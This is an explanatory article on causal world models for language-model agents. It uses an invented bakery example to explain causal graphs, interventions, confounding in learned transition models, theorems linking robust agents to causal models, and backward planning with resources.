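# Causal world models for language-model agents: how explicit cause-and-effect graphs help planning, and where they fail

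## What is a causal world model, and what does a language-model agent do with one?

A causal world model is a model of an agent's surroundings that predicts what the agent's actions will change. Its core is a causal graph, which links variables with arrows that run from direct causes to their effects. In recent years researchers have given such graphs to language-model agents, or had the agents build their own, hoping to improve their planning. The graphs and the mathematics of interventions come from the older field of causal inference, which studies what we can learn about cause and effect from data. Automated planning, an older branch of artificial intelligence that works out sequences of actions to reach a goal, contributed the practice of listing what each action requires and what it changes.

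### From reacting to predicting

A language-model agent is a language model that chooses actions in a loop. It reads a goal and a record of events so far, picks an action (such as a web search, a terminal command or an order to a supplier), receives the result as text, and picks again. *CauProphet* (Wu and Lu, 2026) describes assistants such as Claude Code and Codex as running repeated cycles of reasoning, tool use and observation. The agent rarely sees everything that matters, so *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) separates the state, which is how things really are, from the observation, which is the part that reaches the agent. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from the history of observations and actions.

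A policy can work without predicting anything. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes many current agents as largely reactive, meaning that each step maps the latest observation to the next action. A web agent may pick a link without modeling where it leads, and a coding agent may patch a file without simulating how the change affects the running program.

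A world model is anything that predicts the next state of the surroundings from the present state and an action. In symbols, ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ), where M is the model, s the state, a the action and t the step. Before acting, the agent uses the model to predict the results of several candidate actions and compares them. It can also simulate several steps, called a rollout, by feeding each predicted state back into the model with another action. *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides the model's work into determining whether an action is possible in the present state and, if it is, predicting the state that follows.

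### A bakery as a causal graph

In an invented example, a language-model agent runs a bakery. It buys flour, books time in a shared oven, sets an advertising budget, and sells bread. A loaf takes 0.5 kg of flour, flour costs €1 per kg, and an oven-hour bakes 10 loaves. Seven variables describe a day's business, and the arrows into each are as follows.

| Variable | Arrows come from | Reason |
|---|---|---|
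| Season | nothing in the graph | the calendar fixes it |
| Oven-hours | nothing in the graph | the agent books them |
| Flour | cash; flour left from the day before | the bakery cannot buy what it cannot pay for |
| Advertising | season; cash | the bakery has usually advertised before holidays, when it had the money |
| Loaves | flour; oven-hours | baking needs both |
| Demand | season; advertising | people buy more bread at some times of year, and adverts may bring in more of them |
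| Cash at closing | cash at opening; flour; advertising; loaves; demand | purchases come out, sales go in |

Cash appears in the graph twice, once for the morning and once for the evening, so the arrows never form a circle. This morning's cash affects this evening's cash, which affects tomorrow's flour. Cash, flour and oven-hours are resources, meaning quantities that actions use up, produce or reserve.

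The missing arrows carry information too. No arrow runs from advertising to loaves, which amounts to a claim that an advert, by itself, bakes no bread. But the graph leaves open how much of anything follows from anything else. For that each variable needs a mechanism, a rule that fixes its value from its direct causes and chance. The mechanism for loaves is

loaves ← min(flour ÷ 0.5, 10 × oven-hours)

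With 30 kg of flour and 5 oven-hours, the flour would stretch to 60 loaves and the oven to 50, so the bakery gets 50. Another 10 kg of flour would cost €10 and add no bread. The mechanism for demand has a different shape:

demand ← b(season) + a × advertising + u

Here b(season) is the usual number of loaves customers ask for at that time of year, a is the number of extra loaves each euro of advertising brings, and u is the effect of chance events such as rain or a street fair. The agent may not know a. If a is zero, the graph should have no arrow from advertising to demand.

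A structural causal model is a causal graph with a mechanism for every variable. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) formally define it as a set of background variables whose values come from outside the model, a set of variables inside the model, a function for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. In the bakery, u is a background variable, and so is whatever sets the calendar.

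### Setting a variable from outside

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. In the formal definition of Bareinboim and colleagues, we replace the function for X with the constant x, keep every other function, and compute the remaining variables. If the agent books three more hours in the oven, do(oven-hours = 8), the loaf mechanism gives min(60, 80) = 60, and flour is now the limit. If the agent decides to spend €20 on advertising regardless of the season, do(advertising = 20), the arrows from season and cash into advertising disappear, but the arrow from advertising to demand and the rule behind it stay the same.

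A causal graph can be compact because an action overrules one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop the theory, set out this idea in Pearl (2013), *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a 1994 paper that went online much later. To specify an action, one need only name the mechanism it overrules. The consequences follow from the remaining mechanisms, even for actions that nobody had in mind when drawing the graph. Pearl uses a barometer to illustrate the difference between observing and acting. A low reading is evidence of a storm, but not if someone has forced the reading down by hand.

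Bareinboim and colleagues show the same thing with exact numbers. Someone rolls two dice out of sight, and an observer learns only their sum and difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show one, so the difference must be 0. If the observer instead ignores the dice and reports a sum of 2 regardless, written do(sum = 2), the chance that the difference is 0 stays at 1 in 6.

All this assumes that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. That assumption could fail for the bakery if a large enough advertising campaign provoked a rival into cutting prices, because b(season) would then no longer describe the remaining customers.

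### Three levels of question

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Each level has its own notation and corresponds to a different question about the bakery.

Association describes how variables occur together, for example how many loaves customers ask for on days when the bakery spends €20 on advertising. The agent can look this up in its sales records as P(demand | advertising = 20), the probability of each level of demand given that amount of advertising.

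An intervention question is about the effect of an action, such as how many loaves customers will ask for if the agent spends €20 on advertising tomorrow. This is written P(demand | do(advertising = 20)). It can differ from P(demand | advertising = 20), which describes demand on days when the agent spent €20, because the season affects both advertising and demand. The season is therefore a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome.

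A counterfactual concerns one particular past case. Last Saturday the agent bought no advertising and customers asked for 40 loaves. How many would they have asked for if the agent had spent €20 on advertising? No experiment can answer this directly, because last Saturday can't be repeated.

A model that can answer questions on one level can also answer those on the levels below it, but not necessarily those above. Pearl gives the example of a shop trying to predict what will happen if it doubles a price. Past sales data alone are not enough, because earlier price rises happened under the market conditions of their time. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost every structural causal model, data from one level do not determine the answer to every question on the higher levels. According to Pearl, answering counterfactual questions requires knowing the mechanisms themselves, whereas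 some questions about interventions can be answered with only the graph and suitable data.

A planning agent mostly uses the middle level, because a plan is a sequence of interventions. It needs the third level when it looks back at a failure to work out which of its choices caused it.

### Four things that go by the name of world model

The term "world model" is used loosely. Zhu notes that people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and models that produce actions along with predictions. For language-model agents, the term covers four quite different things, and each lacks something a planner may want.

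**A language model that imagines the next state.** This kind of world model is the easiest to set up. In the game-playing agent of *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a language model receives the current state, a candidate action and the rules the agent has worked out so far. It writes a chain of reasoning, then predicts the next state and reward in ordinary prose. If asked about baking 60 loaves, such a model might predict that the shelves will be full and the flour running low. That is sensible, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the kilograms add up. The prediction also depends on what the language model has learned about the domain, and no training text describes this bakery's oven. Errors also accumulate. Li and colleagues cite tests in which language models identified the right next state more than 75% of the time but rarely passed 65% when the measure was agreement with a whole procedure.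 Another survey, *World Models* (2026), reports that accuracy falls substantially as rollouts grow longer.

**A learned transition model** is trained on records of the form "state, action, next state". It can be very accurate in situations similar to its training data. Li and colleagues report about 99% accuracy on single steps in ALFWorld and SciWorld, two text-based environments for household tasks and school science. The benefit of more data levelled off at around 20,000 recorded runs in these closed worlds, but the model was still improving at 70,000 in a simulated web shop. Even at 99% accuracy per step, a fifty-step rollout would be free of errors only about 60% of the time if errors were independent and nothing corrected them.

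A transition model doesn't represent the reasons for its predictions. One trained on the bakery's books might forecast tomorrow's cash closely without estimating separately what advertising contributes. It learns what followed an action in the records, when the bakery was choosing actions by its usual habits. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, distinguish this observational transition from the interventional one, which describes what follows when the agent itself imposes the action.

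**A list of preconditions and effects** is the classical planner's world model. A precondition is something that must hold before an action can succeed. In STRIPS, the notation that later ones followed, each action has its preconditions, a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) explains that any fact on neither of those two lists stays as it was. Xie and colleagues produced a modern version for cooking. They prompted GPT-4 to write more than two thousand action plans of about twenty steps each, with preconditions and effects for every step, and used these to train one language model to predict preconditions and another to predict effects.

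Such a list is easy to check, and it rules out impossible actions, which the other kinds may allow. But basic STRIPS represents only facts that are true or false, so it needs an extension to handle amounts. Indirect effects are a deeper problem. Pearl's 1994 paper objects that the rule "change what is listed, leave the rest" misses them. The entry for "advertise" would have to include the spending, the extra customers, the lower stock and the added cash from sales, and the author of the list would have to foresee how all of these vary with the stock of bread. With a causal graph, the agent changes advertising and computes the other effects from the mechanisms for demand and cash.

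A bare causal graph shows which variables an action can affect, but not by how much. From the arrows alone, an agent running a bakery can learn that flour affects the number of loaves, but not that 30 kg is enough for 60. Mechanisms, the functions that determine each variable from its causes, supply the amounts. But even a full structural causal model does not specify which interventions the agent is able to carry out. The expression do(advertising = 500) is well defined even when the till holds only €50. A working planner therefore needs something like preconditions alongside the graph.

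Song and Cai define a fuller causal world model for an agent that works through separate services, such as payment and delivery. Each service has a local mechanism that computes its next state from its current state, the action taken there, the states of the services that directly influence it, and unobserved factors. The graph records which services influence which.

### When a list of actions becomes a causal graph

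Preconditions and effects already look causal, and they are close to a causal graph. The difference is whether one reads each entry as a summary of past records or as a claim about interventions. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) gives the example of a delivery robot that has only handled blue crates. A program that learns from the robot's records may conclude that a crate has to be blue before the robot can deliver it. That entry summarizes the records accurately, but it is false as a claim about interventions, because the robot could still deliver the crate if someone painted it red.

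Verma and Srivastava's remedy is to experiment. An assessment program puts the robot's simulator into chosen starting states to find out what each action requires, then runs chosen actions to find out what each one does. The entries that survive are claims about what would happen if someone changed the state or took the action, and one can draw them as arrows from the action and its preconditions to its effects. Verma and Srivastava also add a variable for whether the action can be executed at all, which puts preconditions in the graph. Their proof covers settings that are fully observable, deterministic and unchanging, so it doesn't cover a bakery.

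A graph can be called causal without anyone having taken this step. *PillagerBench* (2025), a test of agent teams in the video game Minecraft, includes an agent whose causal graph lists the items each action needs and the items it yields. A language model drafts the graph from a description of the game and revises it after each round using a log of events. The design is adapted from Adam, an earlier Minecraft agent that checked relations by intervening. The adapted version relies on observation, so its entries are causal hypotheses, and some may be only correlations.

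Planning researchers use the term "causal graph" for something else. *A Refined View of Causal Graphs and Component Sizes* (2014) defines it as a graph with an arrow from x to y if some action that changes y has x among its preconditions, or if some action changes both. Baking changes both flour and loaves, so the graph has arrows between them in both directions. The arrow from loaves to flour means only that one action changes both. The graph is still useful, because without the arrows for joint changes, a variable's ancestors are exactly the variables that matter for changing it, as *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) points out. But the planner derives the graph from a list of actions it assumes is correct, so the graph is no evidence that the list is correct.

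### What agents do with the graph

The simplest use is to predict an action's outcome before taking it. The 2025 survey *Causal MAS* describes a 2024 system by Gkountouras and colleagues in which the language model proposes an action in plain words and a learned causal world model simulates the outcome. The world model returns a text description of the next state, which the language model can use to reconsider the action. Song and Cai's system can also check an action's prerequisites, block an action that fails the check, and compare the real result with the predicted one. CauProphet, Wu and Lu's agent, builds a graph for each task showing what influences the outcome and how the agent's possible actions could change it. The agent revises the graph as evidence arrives and stores selected findings for later tasks.

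The question is whether writing the graph down makes agents plan better. *CausalPlan* (2025) argues that language-model agents have plenty of common sense and procedural knowledge but often lack robust causal reasoning, which a graph could supply. Xie and colleagues observed that GPT-4 knew the preconditions and effects of actions but did not necessarily apply that knowledge when writing plans, which suggests that a graph might help even when it contains nothing new to the model. Zhu, however, argues that a language model may learn much about how the world responds to actions simply by learning to predict text and records of interaction, and that this knowledge can improve an agent's choices without any explicit prediction at the time of acting. A written graph would then repeat what the model already uses, while adding extra work and any mistakes the graph contains. Distinguishing these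 possibilities requires comparing agents that differ as little as possible apart from the graph.

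## Why can a world model that predicts well still mislead an agent?

A world model fitted to past records can forecast accurately as long as whoever chose the actions keeps choosing them the same way. Once an agent uses the model to choose actions, the way actions are chosen changes, and the forecasts can fail even though the world works exactly as before.

### Advertising in festival weeks

Suppose a human manager ran the bakery before the agent took over. Half the weeks are festival weeks, when customers ask for 100 loaves. In the other weeks they ask for 40. An advertisement raises demand by 10 loaves in either kind of week. The manager knew the festival calendar and advertised in 90% of festival weeks and 10% of the others. The records include whether the bakery advertised and how many loaves customers asked for, but not which weeks had festivals.

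| Kind of week | Share of all weeks | Demand (loaves) |
|---|---|---|
| Festival, with an advertisement | 45% | 110 |
| Festival, without one | 5% | 100 |
| Ordinary, with an advertisement | 5% | 50 |
| Ordinary, without one | 45% | 40 |

Nine out of ten weeks with an advertisement were festival weeks, so average demand in those weeks was 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 50 = 104 loaves. In weeks without an advertisement, the average was 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46. The gap is 58 loaves, although an advertisement adds only 10. The festivals account for the other 48, because they raise demand by 60 and are 80 percentage points more common in weeks with an advertisement.

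Now the agent decides whether to advertise every week. Advertising does not cause festivals, so half of the weeks will still be festival weeks. Average demand will be 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 50 = 80 loaves with advertising and 70 without. If an advertisement costs the profit on 20 loaves, an agent that trusts the records expects to gain the profit on 38 loaves a week but will actually lose the profit on 10.

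The records support a good forecast by the usual standards, since whether the bakery advertised accounts for 72% of the variance in weekly demand. A flour merchant who saw an advertisement in the window under the old manager would have been right to expect demand of about 104. But that forecast relied on the manager deciding when to advertise, and the agent now makes that decision.

The size and even the direction of the mistake depend on the manager's habits. If the manager had advertised mainly to fill quiet weeks, in 10% of festival weeks and 90% of other weeks, the records would show demand of 56 with advertising and 94 without. An agent relying on these records would refuse to advertise even if advertising were free.

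### An error that more data cannot remove

Ten more years of the same manager's records would still give the figures of 104 and 46. Song and Cai prove a general version of this for agents that work through several connected services. In their setting, a hidden factor influences both the action taken in one service and the later state of another. The world model takes the present state X and the action a as input, but not the hidden factor.

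Let F_obs be the best possible predictor of the next state X′ under the old pattern of choices, the one that unlimited records would yield. "Best" means having the lowest mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome. Let R_int be that error once the agent sets the action itself, and let E_int be an average under the same condition. Song and Cai's Theorem 1 is

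R_int(F_obs) ≥ E_int ‖ E_int[X′ | X, do(A = a)] − F_obs(X, a) ‖²

The error under intervention is at least the squared distance between the observational forecast and the true average outcome of the action. The proof splits the error into this squared distance and the scatter of outcomes around their true average, which remains even for a correct causal model with the same information.

In the bakery example, if the agent always advertises, the records-based model forecasts demand of 104 every week, while actual demand is 110 or 50 equally often. Its mean squared error is 0.5 × 6² + 0.5 × 54² = 1,476. A causal model that also lacks festival data forecasts 80 and has an error of 900. The difference between the errors is 576, which is the square of the difference between the two forecasts, (104 − 80)².

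Song and Cai also give a formula for the minimum error when all effects are linear and all chance variation follows a bell curve. The formula is γ²‖V·μ‖², where γ is the strength of the hidden factor's influence on the outcome, V describes how that influence enters, and μ is the difference between the hidden factor's average when someone observes the action and when the agent imposes it. The same arithmetic applies to the bakery, although its hidden factor is a yes-or-no variable. A festival adds 60 loaves, and the share of festival weeks drops from 0.9 to 0.5 when the agent imposes the advertisement, so the forecast is off by 60 × 0.4 = 24 loaves.

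The bound is zero if the hidden factor does not affect the outcome or is unrelated to the choice of action. Theorem 1 therefore describes the damage confounding does where it exists, but not how common confounding is.

Theorem 2 follows the mistake to later variables. For a service j downstream of the service k where the agent acts,

R_int(F_obs; j) − R_int(F_causal; j) = γ²‖T·V·μ‖²

where F_causal is the correct causal predictor and T is the total effect of k on j. To compute T, one multiplies the strengths of the arrows along each path from k to j and adds up the paths. Strong arrows enlarge the original mistake, weak ones shrink it, and paths with opposite signs can cancel it.

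In the bakery, demand affects cash at closing, and cash affects how much flour the bakery can buy next. If a loaf sells for p euros and the bread never runs out, a demand forecast that is 24 loaves too high makes the cash forecast 24p euros too high. If the bakery then spends half its cash on flour at €1 per kg, the flour forecast is 12p kg too high. But the theorem relies on linear effects, and the bakery's are not always linear. With only 50 loaves on the shelves, the bakery sells 50 whether customers ask for 50 or 110, so an error in the demand forecast within that range doesn't affect the cash forecast.

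Song and Cai tested their theory in a simulated system with known mechanisms. When the confounding strength γ was 0, a model fitted to observations was almost as accurate as a causal model, with a mean squared error of 0.043 compared with about 0.040. As they raised γ to 1, the observational model's error rose to 16.309, while the causal model's stayed near 0.040. The difference between the two errors also grew from 1.259 to 4.764 as the rollouts became longer. With more layers of dependency between services, it rose from 3.392 at one layer to 4.239 at eight, with some dips in between.

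The causal model in these tests started with the true graph, so the results measure the value of a correct graph, not of one that an agent has to discover. The simulation also had confounding built in, so its results support the mathematics but are little evidence of how much confounding an agent will meet in practice.

Song and Cai found that the causal model's advantage fell from 0.254 to 0.132 as they made the observed action a better stand-in for the hidden factor. In the bakery, by contrast, a better stand-in makes the forecast worse. If the manager had advertised in every festival week and in no others, the model would forecast 110 loaves after an advertisement, which is 30 too many instead of 24. A stand-in helps an agent only if it still works when the agent chooses the action. A festival calendar would still identify festival weeks, but advertisements would not if the agent decided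 when to run them.

### When observation is enough

The problem disappears if the records include the festivals. Festival weeks had demand of 110 with an advertisement and 100 without, and ordinary weeks 50 and 40. The difference is 10 in both, which is the true effect. In symbols,

P(demand | advertising, season) = P(demand | do(advertising), season)

Madapathi (2026) states in *Outcome-Aware Agents* that observational and interventional predictions coincide if the model takes into account the agent's action and the full state, and nothing unobserved drives both the action and the outcome. An ordinary learned transition model can then predict the effects of actions correctly without a causal graph, if its data cover the relevant actions and states.

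Having too few useful cases in the records can seriously limit an estimate. Two years of the old manager's records contain only about five festival weeks without an advertisement and five ordinary weeks with one, and the whole estimate depends on those ten weeks. If the manager had always followed the habit, the records would allow no comparison.

Whether an agent meets Madapathi's condition depends on where its data come from.

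| Source of the data | Do observed results match the effects of actions? | Bakery example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own randomised trials | Yes | The agent tosses a coin each week to decide whether to advertise |
| The agent's own choices, with a full record of what it read before each one | Yes, for actions it has tried in similar situations | The log includes the festival calendar the agent consulted |
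| The agent's own choices, with a shortened record | Not in general | The agent learned of a festival from an email, but the log keeps only the sales |
| Other people's choices | Not in general | The manager knew the calendar, but the records leave it out |

Randomised trials work even when the agent cannot see the confounder. Because a coin toss is unrelated to the calendar, festivals are equally common in weeks with and without advertising, and the averages approach 80 and 70. But the trial takes a long time, because demand varies by 30 loaves on either side of these averages. The agent would need about 72 weeks of each kind to estimate the effect with a standard error of 5 loaves, and far fewer if its records included the season.

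Hidden state biases a world model's forecasts only when it also influenced the choice of action, or is connected with something that did. If unrecorded rain changes demand but had no influence on the decision to advertise, it makes the forecasts less certain without biasing them. An agent's own history can introduce bias. A language-model agent chooses actions based on everything in its context, and a world model trained on a summary of that context may lack the fact that prompted the choice.

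Logs of other people's decisions are the least safe source, because people often act on things they don't write down. Much of the text used to train language models is like these logs, describing what people did and what happened next. But the training text also includes explanations of causes and reports of experiments, so a language model is not limited to the correlations in such stories.

Madapathi points out that a graph may be useful even without confounding, because a model can learn efficiently from limited data by recombining separately learned mechanisms to predict new combinations of actions. In simulations where the training data came from random interventions, Madapathi's graph-based model had its largest safety advantage on pairs of simultaneous actions that never occurred in training.

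### What a robust agent must have learned

Some agents perform well in changed conditions without being given a causal graph. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that, under certain assumptions, such agents must have learned a causal model.

In this setup, a causal Bayesian network describes the agent's surroundings. The network is a causal graph that also gives the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. It includes all common causes, even those the agent cannot see. The agent makes one decision, and a known utility function scores the result. Before the agent decides, someone may make a local intervention, which changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables. Setting demand to 40 is a local intervention, and so is adding 10 to it. Interventions can also be mixed, for example by tossing a coin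 to choose between two changes. The agent is told which intervention or mixture it faces but cannot practise under it.

Two assumptions restrict the kind of task:

- The decision does not affect any part of the surroundings that in turn affects the utility. Richens and Everitt call such tasks unmediated.
- No single policy is best under every possible distribution of the surroundings. Otherwise an agent could be robust without knowing anything about them.

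According to their Theorem 1, the best policies for all mixtures of local interventions are enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility. This holds for almost all tasks, except where the numbers balance exactly. By Theorem 2, if an imperfect agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best achievable, its policy determines an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and some weak arrows in the graph may be impossible to recover. Conversely, by Theorem 3, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under these interventions.

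The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose the bakery's agent must choose a large or a small batch before it knows whether demand will be high or low. The large batch earns €20 more than the small one if demand is high and €20 less if it is low. An observer wants to infer the probability p of high demand during a festival from the agent's choices alone.

1. The observer tells the agent that the town will definitely hold a festival. The agent chooses the large batch.
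2. The observer tells it instead that some outside event will force demand to be low. The agent chooses the small batch.
3. The observer offers mixtures, with probability q of the festival and 1 − q of the forced low demand, and finds the value of q at which the agent switches. Suppose it is 0.625.
4. At that point the two batches are equally good, so the overall chance of high demand must be one half. High demand can come only from the festival part of the mixture, so 0.625 × p = 0.5, and p = 0.8.

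If the same procedure with the festival cancelled gives a probability of 0.2, then festivals affect demand, and the graph needs an arrow from festivals to demand. The full proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back through their causes.

The 2024 theorem assumes that a decision doesn't affect the payoff by changing the agent's surroundings. This holds for batch size, since baking more bread doesn't change how much customers want, but not for advertising, which affects profit by changing demand. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most of what an agent does when it plans, including the standard sequential problems in which each action changes the state for the next. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks because they thought the assumption mainly simplified their proofs.

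*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since proved a version for tasks in which the agent's actions do affect its surroundings, and applies it to sequential problems that the agent can only partly observe. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives an algorithm for recovering the model. The algorithm requires an agent that always chooses optimally, a known utility function and advance knowledge of the decision's immediate neighbours in the graph. It recovers the probabilities for every variable except those the decision directly affects. For an agent choosing whether to advertise, that exception would be demand, so the algorithm would not estimate how many more loaves customers want because of an advertisement.

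These results assume the agent is robust to a very wide range of changes, including changes to variables it never sees. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model. They also note that training an agent to earn rewards does not guarantee that it learns a causal model. If the training data fit several causal models equally well, the agent cannot learn which one is true, and so cannot be robust to such a wide range of changes. An agent that has only the old manager's records faces this limit, however capable it is.

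### Agents that pursue many goals

A related theorem concerns agents that pursue many different goals in a fixed environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assume that the environment has finitely many states, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities of moving between states are constant. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success is assumed to be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable.

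Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate δ of 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the truth with goals of up to 101 steps, and within about 0.0075 with goals of up to 10,001 steps. An agent that can reach long sequences of goals must therefore have learned accurate transition probabilities, even if it often fails.

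The proof again uses the point where the agent switches between two options. Suppose each try at lighting the bakery's unreliable oven succeeds with probability 0.7. An observer asks the agent to make ten tries and choose in advance between two goals, at most r successes or more than r. With r = 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance, so an optimal agent chooses it. With r = 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so the agent switches. The observer can infer from the switch that the median number of successes is 7 out of 10, which puts the probability near 0.7. More tries give a more precise estimate.

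An agent that plans only one step ahead does not need to know the transition probabilities. It needs to know which action is most likely to succeed immediately, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices can reveal nothing about these probabilities.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities still became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

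*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments the agent only partly observes. The second extension requires goals that refer to the true state, which an agent can achieve without knowing it has done so. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. This distinction matters considerably for an agent that receives all its information as text, because "get the oven lit" concerns the true state, while "get a message saying the oven is lit" concerns an observation.

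### Why transition probabilities need not reveal the graph

The 2025 theorem concerns world models made up of transition probabilities, which generally do not determine a causal graph. Richens and colleagues explain the difference with two variables that change within the same step. The transition probabilities give the chance of each combination of new values, but almost any such probabilities are compatible with a causal arrow in either direction between the two variables.

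Suppose a model of the bakery gives these probabilities for next week, whatever the agent does:

| | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|
| Festival | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| No festival | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Two explanations fit the table equally well. In the first, half of all weeks have festivals, and a festival raises the chance of high demand from 0.2 to 0.8. In the second, half of all weeks have high demand, and high demand raises the chance of a festival from 0.2 to 0.8. Both give the same forecasts unless something outside the table intervenes. If a rival bakery closes and its customers make demand high, the chance of a festival stays at 0.5 under the first explanation but rises to 0.8 under the second.

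An agent that must cope with changes made by others needs to identify which causal structure produces the transition probabilities. It doesn't need to do this to pursue different goals in unchanged surroundings, because it can predict the results of its own actions from the probabilities alone. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new surroundings requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Transition probabilities do contain some causal information, and Richens and colleagues leave open how much of it a goal-pursuing agent needs.

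### Implicit knowledge and written graphs

The theorems of 2024 and 2025 both concern knowledge that an agent holds implicitly. Richens and Everitt call a robust policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone who knew the whole policy could answer the same causal questions, though this might take a huge number of queries about imaginary situations. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

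Neither theorem shows that an agent needs a written graph. They suggest that an agent could become robust without one, since the training that made it robust would also have taught it the causal model. But both theorems assume a competent agent and infer what it must know, so they don't help an agent that is not yet competent. A correct written graph could give such an agent information it lacks. In the bakery, the agent could see from arrows running from season to both advertising and demand that the gap of 58 loaves mixes the effect of advertising with the effect of season. To learn that the true effect of advertising is 10, it would still have to obtain the festival calendar or run a trial of its own.

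## How does an agent plan with a graph of actions and resources?

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one that satisfies a goal. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) defines a planning problem by the possible states, the available actions, a transition function T that gives the next state for each state and action, a starting state, and a set of goal states. A solution is a list of actions for which sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ) at every step and the last state is a goal state. A causal graph with mechanisms supplies T in parts, one for each variable. An agent can learn a good deal about the plan from the graph's arrows before it tries out any sequence of actions.

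### Working back from an order for thirty loaves

A café orders thirty loaves for the end of the second day. The bakery has 5 kg of flour, €20 and two hours in the shared oven each day. Flour is the only cost in the graph, and the plan is only as good as that assumption. The agent works back from the goal:

1. The café needs 30 loaves by the end of the second day. Baking is the only action that produces loaves.
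2. The arrows into loaves come from flour and oven-hours. According to the loaf mechanism, 30 loaves take 30 × 0.5 = 15 kg of flour and 30 ÷ 10 = 3 oven-hours.
3. The bakery has 5 kg of flour, so it is 10 kg short. Buying is the only action that adds flour, and 10 kg costs €10.
4. Buying 10 kg requires €10 in cash. The bakery has €20, so this condition already holds and the agent can stop here.
5. Two oven-hours bake at most 20 loaves, so neither day is long enough for the whole order. At least 10 loaves must come from each day.

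The resulting plan is to buy 10 kg of flour on the first morning, then bake for two hours that day and one hour the next.

At each step, the agent replaces a goal with the preconditions of an action that would achieve it. It stops when every remaining condition already holds. Working backward, the agent considers only buying and baking, whereas working forward it would have to consider everything it could do on the first morning, including actions that have nothing to do with the café. If the bakery could also borrow flour from a neighbour, step 3 would split into two branches, and the agent would have to explore both.

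### Ignoring variables that cannot affect the goal

A variable matters to a goal only if a path of arrows leads from it to the goal. Season, advertising and demand have no path to loaves within a single day, so the agent can ignore them.

Over two days, a path does lead from advertising to the café's order. Advertising on the first day may raise demand, higher demand brings in cash by closing time, and that cash can pay for flour on the second morning. If the agent decides to buy all the flour on the first morning, it sets the second day's purchase to zero, which removes the arrow from cash to flour. Advertising then can't affect the order, provided that the bakery doesn't sell the café's loaves to other customers. An agent's plan, as well as its graph, therefore determines what it can safely ignore.

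Dropping variables saves little in a graph of seven, but in a graph of hundreds, each variable the agent drops removes some actions from the search and some text from the prompt.

### Adding up what the actions use

Checking each action's preconditions separately can miss conflicts between actions. Suppose a school also orders ten loaves for the second day, which take 5 kg of flour. An agent that plans this order separately finds 5 kg in the storeroom and buys no more, but the café plan already uses that 5 kg. Although each plan passes its own checks, together they need 20 kg of flour and provide only 15 kg, which leaves the customers ten loaves short.

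The graph shows the conflict because both batches draw on the same flour variable. The agent can add their flour needs, subtract the stock once, and buy the remaining 15 + 5 − 5 = 15 kg for €15. The two batches also need 3 + 1 = 4 oven-hours, which is all the bakery has.

The agent must check that resources are available when they are needed. Flour and cash carry over from one day to the next, so at every moment the total used so far must not exceed the total available so far. Oven time doesn't carry over, so each day's baking must fit within that day's oven hours. If the agent only compared the three hours the café's order needs with the four available over both days, it would accept a plan to bake everything on the second day, when there is time for only 20 loaves. If the café pays on delivery, its money arrives too late to buy the flour for its own order.

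### Simulating a candidate plan

To check a complete plan, the agent applies the actions in order and recomputes the variables they affect.

| Action | Cash | Flour | Loaves for the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | €20 | 5 kg | 0 |
| Day 1: buy 10 kg of flour | €10 | 15 kg | 0 |
| Day 1: bake for two hours | €10 | 5 kg | min(30, 20) = 20 |
| Day 2: bake for one hour | €10 | 0 kg | 20 + min(10, 10) = 30 |

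An agent can also use simulation to compare plans that all reach the goal. The bakery could instead bake for one hour on the first day with the flour it has, buy 10 kg the next morning, and then bake for two hours. This also yields 30 loaves and lets the bakery keep its cash for longer. But if the oven broke down for an hour on the second day, the order would be ten loaves short. Under the original plan, the bakery could lose an hour on either day and still fill the order.

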